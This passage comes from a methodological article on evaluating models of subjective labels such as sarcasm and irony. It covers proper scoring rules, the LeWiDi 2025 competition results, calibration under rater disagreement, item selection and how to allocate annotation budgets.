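Using more raters reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Under Manhattan distance, the best prediction is the median of the shares that different groups of raters might produce. With five raters, that median is a unanimous vote whenever more than 87% of all readers hold the same view. If the true share is 90%, a model would therefore score better on average by predicting 100% than by predicting 90%.

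The Brier score and cross-entropy are proper scoring rules, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true share. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) uses the Brier score for soft labels and notes this property. With two labels, a true share p and n raters, sampling noise adds 2p(1 − p) / n to the expected Brier score whatever the model predicts, so the noise doesn't favor one model over another.

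### Measuring distance on a graded scale

Manhattan distance also ignores the order of the points on a scale. Take the "hi" exchange with Steve, which four raters scored 1, 3, 1 and 2 for sarcasm. Here are two predictions of how people would rate it from 1 to 6:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | | |
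| Prediction A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Prediction B | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.75 |

Prediction B is much worse, since under it half of all raters would find a plain "hi" completely sarcastic, but the two Manhattan distances are equal. Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. For prediction A, a quarter of the ratings must move one point and another quarter two points, so the distance is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.75. For prediction B, a quarter must move from 6 to 2 and a quarter from 6 to 3, so the distance is 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75.

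The formula Σ |M − H| gives the same result, where M and H are the predicted and observed shares of ratings at or below each point from 1 to 5. Because it adds absolute differences, Wasserstein distance also rewards overconfidence when there are few raters.

### The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition

The Learning With Disagreements competition (LeWiDi) tests systems on datasets that keep every annotator's answer. The 2021 and 2023 editions scored soft labels with cross-entropy. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped cross-entropy for the third edition, citing a 2024 assessment by Rizzi and others. Rizzi's team had found that it had several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan and Euclidean distances suited two-label tasks better. The new scores are easier to read because a perfect prediction always gets 0. But the organisers replaced a proper scoring rule with measures that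 reward overconfidence, on datasets with only about four to six raters per item.

| Dataset | Items | What annotators did | Annotators in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | 7,036 replies | Rated sarcasm from 1 to 6 | 872 |
| MultiPICo | 18,778 replies | Chose ironic or not ironic | 506 |
| Paraphrase dataset | 500 pairs of questions | Rated from −5 to 5 how closely the questions paraphrase each other | 4 |
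| VariErr NLI | 500 pairs of texts | Chose one or more of three inference labels | 4 |

MultiPICo contains short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages. About five crowd workers read each post and reply and decided whether the reply was ironic. In one exchange, the post "Oh dear" gets the reply "It's ok, wine has fixed everything", which all three annotators called ironic.

The competition had two tasks. In the soft-label task, systems predicted the share of annotators who gave each answer. The organisers scored these predictions by Wasserstein distance for sarcasm and paraphrase, which annotators rated on a scale, and by Manhattan distance for irony and inference. In the per-annotator task, systems predicted each annotator's answer. The organisers used the error rate for irony and inference, and the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, divided by the range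 of the scale, for sarcasm and paraphrase.

A system can correctly predict how many annotators chose each label but be wrong about which annotators chose it. Suppose three of five annotators call a reply ironic. A system that predicts three "ironic" votes has a perfect soft label, but if it assigns two of those votes to the annotators who voted "not ironic", it gets four of the five annotators wrong.

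Fifty-three people registered and 15 teams submitted predictions, 11 of them for the per-annotator task. These are the scores for the top three teams and the organisers' two baselines, one that always gives the most frequent answer or distribution in the training data and one that guesses at random:

| Task and dataset | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Most frequent | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
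| Soft label, sarcasm | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Soft label, irony | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Soft label, paraphrase | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
| Soft label, inference | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |
| Per annotator, sarcasm | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.239 | 0.352 |
| Per annotator, irony | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.316 | 0.499 |
| Per annotator, paraphrase | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
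| Per annotator, inference | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.345 | 0.497 |

Opt-ICL won both tasks overall. On sarcasm, it missed individual ratings by about 0.8 of a point on the six-point scale, compared with 1.2 points for a baseline that guessed the most frequent answer. On irony, which was harder, its predicted shares were off by 21 percentage points on average, against 26 for the baseline. It got 28.9% of individual irony judgments wrong, only 2.7 percentage points better than the baseline, and no other team beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin.

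Some of the error in the irony shares is sampling noise. With five raters, a system that predicted the true share of readers exactly would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.38 on replies that split readers evenly and 0.24 on those that split them 90 to 10. Predicting unanimity on the 90-to-10 replies would lower that distance to 0.20. Any further improvement would require information about the particular raters, such as their past answers.

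The top three systems all used such information to predict each annotator's answer, then combined the predictions into shares. Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe the winner in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. They further trained Gemma 3 12B, a medium-sized open language model, on more than 40 datasets, many of them with varied human answers, and then on each competition dataset. To predict an answer, they filled the prompt with as many of the annotator's earlier ratings as would fit, about 29 for sarcasm and 16 for irony.

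They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On the sarcasm soft labels, showing the model one earlier rating instead of many raised the error from 0.746 to 0.851, and skipping the training on the sarcasm data raised it to 0.963. Leaving out the annotators' age and gender made almost no difference (0.751). Annotators' past answers were evidently far more informative than the available demographic data.

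For sarcasm and inference, Sorensen and Choi produced their soft labels by averaging the predicted shares with the model's single best answer for each annotator, because this scored better on the development data. The improvement could mean that the measure rewards overconfidence, or that the model's probabilities had been too cautious. Another team, PromotionGo, tied for first place on the irony soft labels after training its model directly to minimise Manhattan distance.

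The runner-up needed no training. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o with ten of each annotator's earlier answers, and the resulting soft labels for sarcasm were statistically tied with Opt-ICL's. But the method depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B did worse than the most-frequent baseline on the irony soft labels, perhaps because they handled some of the nine languages poorly.

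Ignatev and colleagues also found that the models often predicted that annotators would all agree on exchanges that looked straightforward but had divided them. In one exchange, a post recalled when people could live on small coins and a silver rupee was a day's pay, and the reply was "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators called that reply ironic.

Twinhter, a BERT model trained on pairs of texts and annotators, got the best or joint-best scores on the two small datasets. Teams usually ranked similarly on the two tasks, but BoN Appetite beat the most-frequent baseline on irony shares (0.466 to 0.518) while getting 41% of individual irony judgments wrong, compared with the baseline's 32%. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so these results don't show how well a system would predict the judgments of new annotators.

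### Calibration against a majority that hides disagreement

Researchers often check a model's confidence by measuring calibration. A classifier is calibrated if it is right on 70% of the items for which it is 70% confident, and similarly at other levels. To compute expected calibration error, researchers group items by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of items in its group.

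Calibration error is a poor measure when "right" means matching a majority vote. Suppose 70% of readers find each of 100 remarks sarcastic, and a model gives each remark a 0.70 probability of being sarcastic. The majority label is always "sarcastic", so the model has 100% accuracy but 70% confidence, and its calibration error is 0.30. The error would fall to zero only if the model predicted 1.00 for every remark, even though 30% of readers don't find them sarcastic.

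Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated this on about 1,500 inference items with 100 votes each. They compared RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task, with an "oracle" that always gave the exact human shares. They also applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, a common correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make it less confident. Their alternative measure is half the Manhattan distance between the predicted and human shares:

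| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error against the majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Distance from the human shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle, which predicts the human shares perfectly, had the worst calibration error. Temperature scaling removed almost four-fifths of RoBERTa's calibration error but barely moved its predictions closer to the human shares. It left fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer nearly perfect ones. The items came from a collection selected for close votes, so the oracle's calibration error would be smaller on a random sample.

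Baan and colleagues call their distance a proper scoring rule, but the example with one rater per item shows that it isn't one when each item has few votes. With 100 votes per item, this hardly matters.

Calibration against the majority label is still useful because Chow's rule for declining an item depends on how predictable the gold label is. To test whether a model's confidence matches the share of readers who hear sarcasm, a designer can score it against the label of one randomly chosen reader per remark. The oracle would then be calibrated, since 70% of those labels would be "sarcastic" wherever it predicted 0.70.

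### Can language models predict where people split?

A model can predict majority labels well and still fail to predict which items people disagree on. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions in online comments and preferences between chatbot replies. The study used models with 8 to 671 billion parameters in 60 combinations of model type, size and prompt.

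In over 90% of comparisons, asking a model directly what share of annotators would say yes gave a more accurate estimate than sampling ten answers and counting the yeses. But sampling was better at predicting the majority label.

The study also compared conventional models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which are trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On items with close human votes, the reasoning models were more accurate in only 9 of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen items, they had no consistent disadvantage. Asking conventional models to reason step by step usually helped, so reasoning itself did not cause the disadvantage on items with close votes. Ni and colleagues read 40 items on which DeepSeek's reasoning and conventional models differed. In 34 of them, the reasoning model concentrated on the annotation guidelines and assumed that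 everyone would apply them the same way, while the conventional model considered people's different backgrounds.

But the test on close votes favors any model that answers near 50%. It included only items on which the minority had between a third and half of the votes, so a program that always answered 50% would be off by at most 17 percentage points. Without example items in the prompt, the language models' average errors ranged from 19 to 29 points. A model could therefore outscore them without understanding the items, and the reasoning models' poor results may reflect overconfidence more than a failure to recognize other people's views.

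The random items give better evidence of whether a model can identify which items divide people. For each item, Ni and colleagues calculated p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" answers. This value is highest for an even split and zero for a unanimous vote. They correlated the values for people with those for the models. Without example items, the best language model had a correlation of 0.46 on hate speech but only 0.18 on ambiguous emotions. DeBERTa, a far smaller model trained on thousands of human votes, scored 0.55 and 0.29. On preferences between chatbot replies, however, DeBERTa scored only 0.02, while the best language model scored 0.23.

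This correlation needs to be reported with a measure of the distance between the predicted and true shares, because a model that predicts 0.8 when the true share is 0.2 matches the amount of disagreement but gets the majority wrong.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak link between how varied a model's answers were and how varied people's were. Four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled 2,000 Reddit comments with 28 emotion categories, 40 times per comment. The correlation was 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a version of RoBERTa trained on the same kind of data. The language models matched people best on emotions with obvious cue words, such as gratitude and love, and much less well where readers had to infer the feeling from context. This suggests they would also match people poorly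 on sarcasm, which often has no cue words. But the study counted repeated answers, which Ni and colleagues had found to be the weaker method, and only three to five people labelled each comment, which lowers any correlation.

Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, measured models' uncertainty from their label probabilities instead of from repeated answers. They gave 13 vision-language models 225 statements, each paired once with a caption and once with the picture that the caption described. Five people had judged whether each statement followed. The models' uncertainty had a median correlation with human disagreement of 0.24 for captions and 0.15 for pictures.

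Their annotators also rated their own confidence from 1 to 6. For captions, average confidence was 5.4 on unanimous items and 4.7 on items that split people three to two, so the people who disagreed were still mostly sure of their answers. A model's uncertainty about its own answer is therefore different from a prediction that people will disagree, and a model could be good at estimating one and bad at estimating the other.

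Training on soft labels doesn't necessarily teach a model to recognise disputed items either. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that the models were only slightly better than a simple word-count method at telling contested comments from unanimous ones. Soft-label training brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. An average score over all comments would hide this trade-off, so a designer should report results separately for unanimous and divided items.

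None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and only the LeWiDi competition covered sarcasm. The results show that a model can predict majority labels accurately and still be poor at predicting how people's judgments split, but they don't set a limit on what current models can do.

### What a soft label leaves out

A soft label describes only the group of raters who produced it. Suppose 10% of Americans and 80% of Dutch readers would find "William is such a Cheesehead!" derogatory. A group with equal numbers of each gives a soft label of 0.45, while one that is 90% American gives 0.17. A model that predicts 0.45 is exactly right for the first group and off by 0.28 for the second. Testing on new annotators solves only part of this problem. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* trained models on the votes of 80 annotators, tested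 them on the votes of 20 others, and reached the same conclusions, but all 100 annotators came from the same pool.

Soft labels also count mistakes as opinions. If every reader considers a remark sincere but one in ten marks it sarcastic by mistake, the soft label is 0.10 "sarcastic", and a model that correctly predicts zero gets a Manhattan distance of 0.20. The LeWiDi organisers used the first-round labels from VariErr NLI, so systems earned credit for predicting labels that the annotators later withdrew.

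Errors in the original labels can also make soft labels look more useful for training than they are. When Pavlovic and colleagues collected new votes on images of digits, the most common label differed from the original one for about 3% of handwritten digits and 33% of computer-generated ones. Earlier studies had compared models trained on original labels with models trained on new soft labels, so some of the improvement may have come from corrected labels. To separate the two effects, Pavlovic and colleagues also trained models on the new majority labels. Soft labels still improved accuracy somewhat, but their main benefit was bringing the models' probabilities closer to human opinion on difficult images.

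If annotators had to choose one label, the shares also depend on how they chose when both labels seemed acceptable. In the earlier example, a model that predicts 0.70 correctly estimates the share of readers who would accept "sarcastic", but soft-label scoring treats the prediction as 32 points too high because only 38% chose that label.

Finally, a vote share doesn't measure how well the evidence supports a reading. Suppose 70% of readers take the sarcastic praise of Biden at face value because they don't know the author's politics. The soft label is then 0.30 "sarcastic". This is the right target for a model that predicts readers' reactions, but a model that correctly detects the author's intention and predicts 0.95 gets a worse score than one that predicts 0.30. The annotators' written explanations in the paraphrase and inference datasets could help a designer find such cases, but none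 of the distances uses them.

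## Choosing items and raters, and reporting the result

A model's score also depends on which remarks are in the test and who judged them. Designers change the same model's score when they delete remarks that divided the annotators, add sarcastic ones until the classes are equal, or seek out borderline cases.

### Deleting disputed items

Builders of sarcasm datasets sometimes leave out disputed items to get cleaner labels. Oraby, Harrison and colleagues (2017) did this for Sarcasm Corpus V2, the debate posts used in the transfer tests described earlier. As they report in *Creating and Characterizing a Diverse Corpus of Sarcasm in Dialogue*, they collected nine votes on each of 11,040 posts, counted a post as sarcastic only if it had at least six sarcastic votes, and set aside those with five. Based on their percentages, they set aside about 1,200 posts, or roughly a third of those with a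 sarcastic majority.

The 3,260 non-sarcastic posts in the main part of the corpus came from other sources. A program had filtered out 900 of them at the start because they contained wording typical of sincere posts. A model can probably recognise many of these 900 from the wording alone, which may partly explain the high scores that later models got on this corpus.

Deletion makes most sense when each question has one right answer. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, keeps only those that two independent experts both answered correctly. Even so, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of 165 as probably mislabelled. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) calls deletion the simplest way to handle ambiguous items, and suggests still testing ambiguity through multiple-choice questions that pair one debatable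 answer with others that are plainly wrong. A sarcasm test could show four replies, one arguably sarcastic and three clearly sincere, and ask which is the most sarcastic.

The Yorùbá dataset of Jimoh and colleagues includes texts with split votes, so we can calculate the effect of deleting them. Without these 73 texts, models that copy the lenient, middle and strict annotators would all score 100% instead of 89% to 99%, even though the annotators disagree about where sarcasm begins. The share of texts labeled sarcastic would also fall from 41% to 36%, because most of the split texts have that label.

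Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, measured how much scores depend on easy items. They took 1,173 tweets from the test set of OffensEval 2020, a competition in detecting offensive language, and collected five new votes on each. They then calculated the average F1 of 81 submitted systems at each level of agreement:

| Votes | Share of tweets | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
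| 5 to 0 | 76% | 0.915 |
| 4 to 1 | 15% | 0.817 |
| 3 to 2 | 10% | 0.656 |

With this mix of tweets, the systems average about 0.88. Keeping only the unanimous tweets would raise that to 0.92, and using equal numbers from each row would lower it to 0.80. The mixed figures are approximate because F1 scores don't average exactly. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) found a similar decline with several models on another set of tweets.

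Systems score low on the 3-to-2 tweets partly because a new panel of five would often reverse such a close vote. But the labels on these tweets still contain some information. When Leonardelli and colleagues trained a classifier only on disputed tweets, its F1 was 0.64, and it fell to 0.51 when they replaced the training labels with random ones. Collecting more votes on disputed items is therefore better than deleting them.

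A designer who does delete items should publish the scores with and without them. *RECON* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, did this for eight items flagged as ambiguous, and removing them raised one of its scores only from 0.654 to 0.656. But those eight came from a sample of 200 items, and at the same rate, about 49 of the 1,214 unchecked items would also be ambiguous.

The choice of items to check can also bias the result. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, selected 40 of its 380 multiple-choice questions for expert review: the 20 that the fewest of its 21 models had answered correctly and 20 that all of them had. It then recomputed the scores on the questions that passed review. Reviewing the questions that models fail is an efficient way to find errors in the answer key, but reviewing only those questions raises scores, because it removes undeserved failures and leaves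 undeserved successes in place.

### Balancing the classes and looking for hard cases

Sarcasm is rare, so a random sample contains few examples. Oraby and colleagues cite estimates of 12% for online debates and 8% for conversations between friends. In *Sarcasm Detection in a Disaster Context* (2023), annotators found 820 sarcastic tweets about hurricanes, 5.5% of the sample, and the researchers added an equal number of non-sarcastic tweets for their main experiments. *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (2018) reports that users tagged only 0.53% of comments as sarcastic in one large Reddit forum, compared with 50% in the balanced version of the data. (The true rate is higher, since many people don't use the tag.)

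A balanced test gives a more reliable estimate of recall for the same number of items, but its precision and F1 don't carry over to ordinary text. Suppose a model detects 80% of sarcastic remarks and wrongly flags 20% of sincere ones:

| Share of remarks that are sarcastic | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 12% (online debates) | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
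| 5.5% (hurricane tweets) | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

On the hurricane tweets, four out of five "sarcastic" answers from the model would be wrong. A report on a balanced test should therefore give recall and the false-alarm rate separately, so that readers can calculate precision for their own data. ROC AUC also doesn't depend on class balance. The survey by Joshi and colleagues describes a study that reported it for both balanced and skewed data.

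Artificial balance can also make the sincere class too easy to identify, because most randomly chosen sincere remarks look nothing like sarcasm. Oraby and colleagues avoided this in two smaller parts of their corpus by searching for phrases that occur in both classes. Annotators judged 87% of posts with "oh wait" sarcastic, but only 44% of those with "wow" and 30% of those with "really?" If both classes contain "wow", a model cannot score well by spotting that word.

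Leonardelli and colleagues looked for borderline cases. They trained five slightly different versions of BERT on older data and ran them on 400,000 tweets. All five versions agreed on 92% of the tweets, but the researchers selected equal numbers for annotation from the unanimous, 4-to-1 and 3-to-2 groups. Human annotators then split 3 to 2 on 28% of the selected tweets, compared with an estimated 12% of the whole collection. Rhetorical questions, like the one in the creationist reply, were common among the tweets that split annotators 3 to 2.

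Leonardelli and colleagues recommend including more ambiguous items in test sets. This gives enough disputed items to analyse, but the unweighted average is then taken over an artificial mixture of items. A designer can correct for this by recording how likely each item was to be selected and weighting the results accordingly.

### How to spend 6,000 ratings

With a fixed budget, more raters per item means fewer items. These are four ways to spend 6,000 ratings:

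| Items × raters | Standard error of an evenly split item's share | Standard error of 80% accuracy | Chance that the vote misses a 60% majority | Chance of ranking the better model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 × 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 points | 40% | 94% |
| 2,000 × 3 | 0.29 | 0.9 points | 35% | 88% |
| 600 × 10 | 0.16 | 1.6 points | 27% | 78% |
| 240 × 25 | 0.10 | 2.6 points | 15% | 70% |

The first standard error is √(0.25 / K) for K raters, and the second is √(0.16 / N) for N items. The last column compares models with true accuracies of 77% and 75%, assuming that each rater gives the correct label 80% of the time and that the raters' and models' errors are independent.

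One rater per item is best for ranking the two models, and Dorner and Hardt (2024) show in *Don't Label Twice* that this holds generally. If raters are correct with probability q and the models' true accuracies differ by ε, the expected difference in their test scores is (2q − 1)ε. At q = 0.8, a true lead of 2 points shrinks to 1.2 but does not reverse. Taking the majority of three raters raises it to 1.6 points, but that doesn't make up for having only a third as many items.

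Dorner and Hardt prove this for large budgets and checked nearly five billion smaller configurations by computer. Exceptions include cases where rating errors systematically favour the worse model or the items themselves are expensive. The result also applies only to ranking models, not to their absolute scores. With one 80%-accurate rater per item, a model that is right 77% of the time would score about 66%. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) warns against treating a score against one rater, or a small panel, as a score against the truth. The error depends partly on how much raters agree, and agreement (kappa) ranges from 0.09 to 0.94 across the public datasets the paper lists.

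To estimate how readers divide, a designer needs more raters. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated an ideal model that draws its answers from the same distribution as people, and a worse one with 30% noise mixed in. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably reveal the difference:

| Data | Best design for accuracy | Best design for Manhattan distance |
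|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

The designs in the last column contain only six to eight items. They can detect noise in a simulation, but eight remarks can't represent the many forms of sarcasm. The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as there were human raters, so some of the benefit of more ratings came from measuring the models better. When Pandita and colleagues instead looked for the narrowest confidence interval, the best number of raters for Manhattan distance on these three datasets was only five to seven.

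Korn and Welty (2026) summarise this work for designers in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They advise adding items to measure agreement with the majority and adding raters to measure the range of opinion. They also say that one to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. The simulations support this for measures of spread, but not for accuracy on tasks with two labels.

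Other research suggests that the right number of ratings per item depends on the measure. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating every document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), however, found cases where as many as 100 ratings per item gave more repeatable results for the same budget. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, which concerns training data, about 10 annotators were enough for a model to learn the share of each label, but the model needed 20 to 50 to learn which items divide people.

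For a small sarcasm test, 600 items with ten raters each is a reasonable compromise. Ten votes are too few to reliably distinguish a remark that splits readers 50-50 from one that splits them 70-30, but the average over a few hundred disputed remarks will be fairly precise.

### Who the raters should be

The number of annotators matters as well as the number of ratings. The rates at which the three Yorùbá annotators marked texts as sarcastic have a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points. If other annotators vary as much, the average rate from three people has a standard error of 7.6 / √3 = 4.4 points from differences in their personal thresholds alone. Labelling more texts would not reduce this error, but using 60 people would reduce it to about 1 point.

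Most budget calculations ignore this problem and treat every rating as independent. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected for it with a dataset in which the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. When the simulation kept those batches together, detecting a difference in accuracy required 2,500 ratings instead of 500. A designer should therefore spread the work over many raters and record an anonymous ID for each one so that others can make the same correction.

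Small panels also hide disagreement between groups. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), people rated the safety of chatbot conversations, and about a quarter of the conversations got 15 to 25 votes on each side. If a conversation split raters evenly, three raters chosen at random would all agree about a quarter of the time. The study also found that agreement differed between Indian and American raters and between men and women.

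The right raters are the people whose reactions the score is supposed to describe. For a company that moderates a British forum, that means the forum's readers, or moderators trained in its policy. Dialect can matter within a country too. Designers can use the finding of *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024), which covers a sarcasm dataset, to identify texts that need raters who speak a particular dialect.

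### When the ranking depends on agreement

Reporting results by level of agreement can change which model looks best. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested this with 300 posts that TikTok had removed, from a collection about a 2024 state election in Saxony, Germany. People answered five yes-or-no questions about each post. Alpha was above 0.667, a common threshold for reliable data, for whether the post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74). It was below the threshold for whether the post was intolerant (0.48), meant to entertain (0.55) or meant to provoke thought (0.38).

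Six vision-language models answered each question five times. For the two reliable questions, Ruiz and colleagues compared the models' majority answers with the human majority. For the other three, they compared the share of "yes" answers with the human share, using the Brier score (lower is better):

| Model | Political (F1) | Saxony (F1) | Intolerant (Brier) | Entertaining (Brier) | Thought-provoking (Brier) |
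|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 3B | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models tended to do best where people agreed but often fell behind medium-sized ones where people disagreed. The question about intolerance shows this most clearly. Qwen 7B was the worst of the six models on both reliable questions but the best on intolerance, ahead of a model ten times its size.

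The pattern is weaker on the other questions. The largest Qwen model had the best score in its family on both of the other disputed questions. In the Gemma family, the medium-sized model beat the largest on two disputed questions, but it also did at least as well on the reliable ones, so it may have been the better model for these posts.

The Brier scores should also be compared with a baseline. If the researchers used the usual formula for a single probability, as their description implies, always answering 50% would score at most 0.25. Thirteen of the 18 scores are 0.25 or higher. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that further training to follow instructions makes models too confident. That would fit these scores, but they didn't test it.

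With only five questions and two families of older models, the study can't show how size affects current systems. It does show that a single average across the five questions would be misleading. A buyer relying on that average to choose a model for detecting intolerance would have rejected Qwen 7B because it did poorly at judging whether a post was political or about Saxony.

### Seven aims for evaluating subjectivity

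Agreement with readers is only part of what a model may need to do with a disputed remark. Khurana and colleagues propose seven aims, or desiderata, for models that handle subjective input. The right-hand column gives a way to test each one with sarcasm:

| The model should | Possible check in a sarcasm test |
|---|---|
| Recognise when an input is subjective | Compare the remarks it calls open with those that divide readers |
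| Recognise which kind of subjectivity is present | Include remarks with two meanings and remarks whose meaning is clear but whose label is disputed |
| Recognise why the input is subjective | Compare its explanation with the annotators' explanations |
| Predict the judgments accurately | Compare its predictions with readers' answers |
| Match how common each opinion is | Compare predicted and observed shares |
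| Represent all perspectives | Report its errors separately for each group of readers |
| Express this without making the answer hard to use | Give the answers to users and see whether they can act on them |

The last two can conflict, because an answer that lists every possible reading may overwhelm the user. Khurana and colleagues don't expect every application to meet all seven aims.

They also reviewed 64 papers to see which of the aims researchers test. Most papers covered only one or two, usually including accurate prediction. None explicitly tested whether a model could identify the kind of subjectivity, and none tested how well it expressed subjectivity to users. Only one directly tested whether a model could identify why an input was open to interpretation. The review was not exhaustive and a single author classified each paper, but a few misclassified papers are unlikely to explain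 gaps this large.

### The case for a yes or no

Many systems still need a binary decision. A forum has to show a post or hide it, and a company counting complaints has to decide whether "great service again" is one. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed that a written policy can settle many borderline cases in advance. Binary scores are also easy to compare, and Dorner and Hardt's result implies that they are cheap to collect when the only aim is to find the better of two classifiers.

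None of this requires annotators to give binary answers or designers to discard the votes. Let h be the share of readers who find a remark sarcastic. Treating it as sarcastic imposes a cost a on each reader who finds it sincere, and treating it as sincere imposes a cost b on each reader who finds it sarcastic. The average cost is a(1 − h) in the first case and bh in the second, so the system should treat the remark as sarcastic when

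h > a / (a + b).

If wrongly treating a sincere remark as sarcastic is as bad as the opposite mistake, the threshold is 0.5. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8, and if it is a quarter as bad, the threshold is 0.2. The creationist reply, with a share of 0.48, counts as sarcastic only at the 0.2 threshold. Two users can therefore derive different binary labels from the same votes, which they couldn't do from majority labels alone.

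Evaluators can use the same penalties to score a model's yes-or-no answers. With a = b = 1, the penalty is 0.52 for calling the creationist reply sarcastic and 0.48 for calling it sincere, so the wrong choice adds only 0.04. A wrong choice on a remark that splits readers 95 to 5 adds 0.90. Accuracy counts each as one error. Scoring by added penalty keeps the binary answer but gives close votes little weight.

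### A worked specification

Suppose a small team wants to know how well models predict readers' reactions to sarcasm in online debates. It has 10,000 replies and can pay for 6,000 judgments, plus a small number of repeats:

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Target reading | Sarcasm perceived by adults in Britain and the United States who read debate forums |
| Items | 600 replies, each shown with the post it answers |
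| Raters | 60 people, 30 from each country, who judge 100 replies each |
| Assignment | Ten raters per reply, five from each country, chosen at random |
| Questions | Is "sarcastic" a reasonable label? Is "not sarcastic"? Is any information missing? |
| Error check | Each rater judges ten replies again after at least a week |
| Model's task | Predict the share of readers who would accept each label |
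| Main score | Accuracy in predicting whether at least half of the raters accept "sarcastic" |
| Second score | Brier score for the predicted shares |
| Unusable replies | Replace with the average shares from a pilot study, and publish the number |

A model can predict a high share for each reading when both are reasonable, so this design needs no neutral answer. The team fixes every rule before running any model and includes the scoring rules in the prompt.

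To choose the replies, the team runs several older classifiers that are unrelated to the models it will test. Suppose they agree that 8,000 replies are not sarcastic and 1,000 are, and disagree about the other 1,000. The team draws 200 replies from each group. A published table might then look like this, with invented results:

| Group | Share of all replies | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
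|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers agreed on "not sarcastic" | 80% | 95% | 96% |
| Classifiers agreed on "sarcastic" | 10% | 85% | 20% |
| Classifiers disagreed | 10% | 60% | 55% |
| Average over the 600 test items | | 80% | 57% |
| Weighted average for all 10,000 replies | 100% | 90.5% | 84.3% |

The model leads the constant answer by 23 points on the test items but only about 6 points on ordinary replies. On replies where the classifiers disagreed, it is barely better than the constant answer. Some of its errors there come from the small panel, since a reply that 40% of all readers would accept as sarcastic has a 37% chance of being accepted by at least five of ten raters. The team can measure this effect by having ten new people judge some of the same replies and counting how often the decision changes.

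The full report would also give the second score, results broken down by country and by how closely the raters agreed, and how often raters changed their answers. To calculate confidence intervals, the team should resample both replies and raters. It should also publish every individual answer.

### Signs that a score cannot be interpreted

Some omissions in a published report make a score impossible to interpret, however good the model is:

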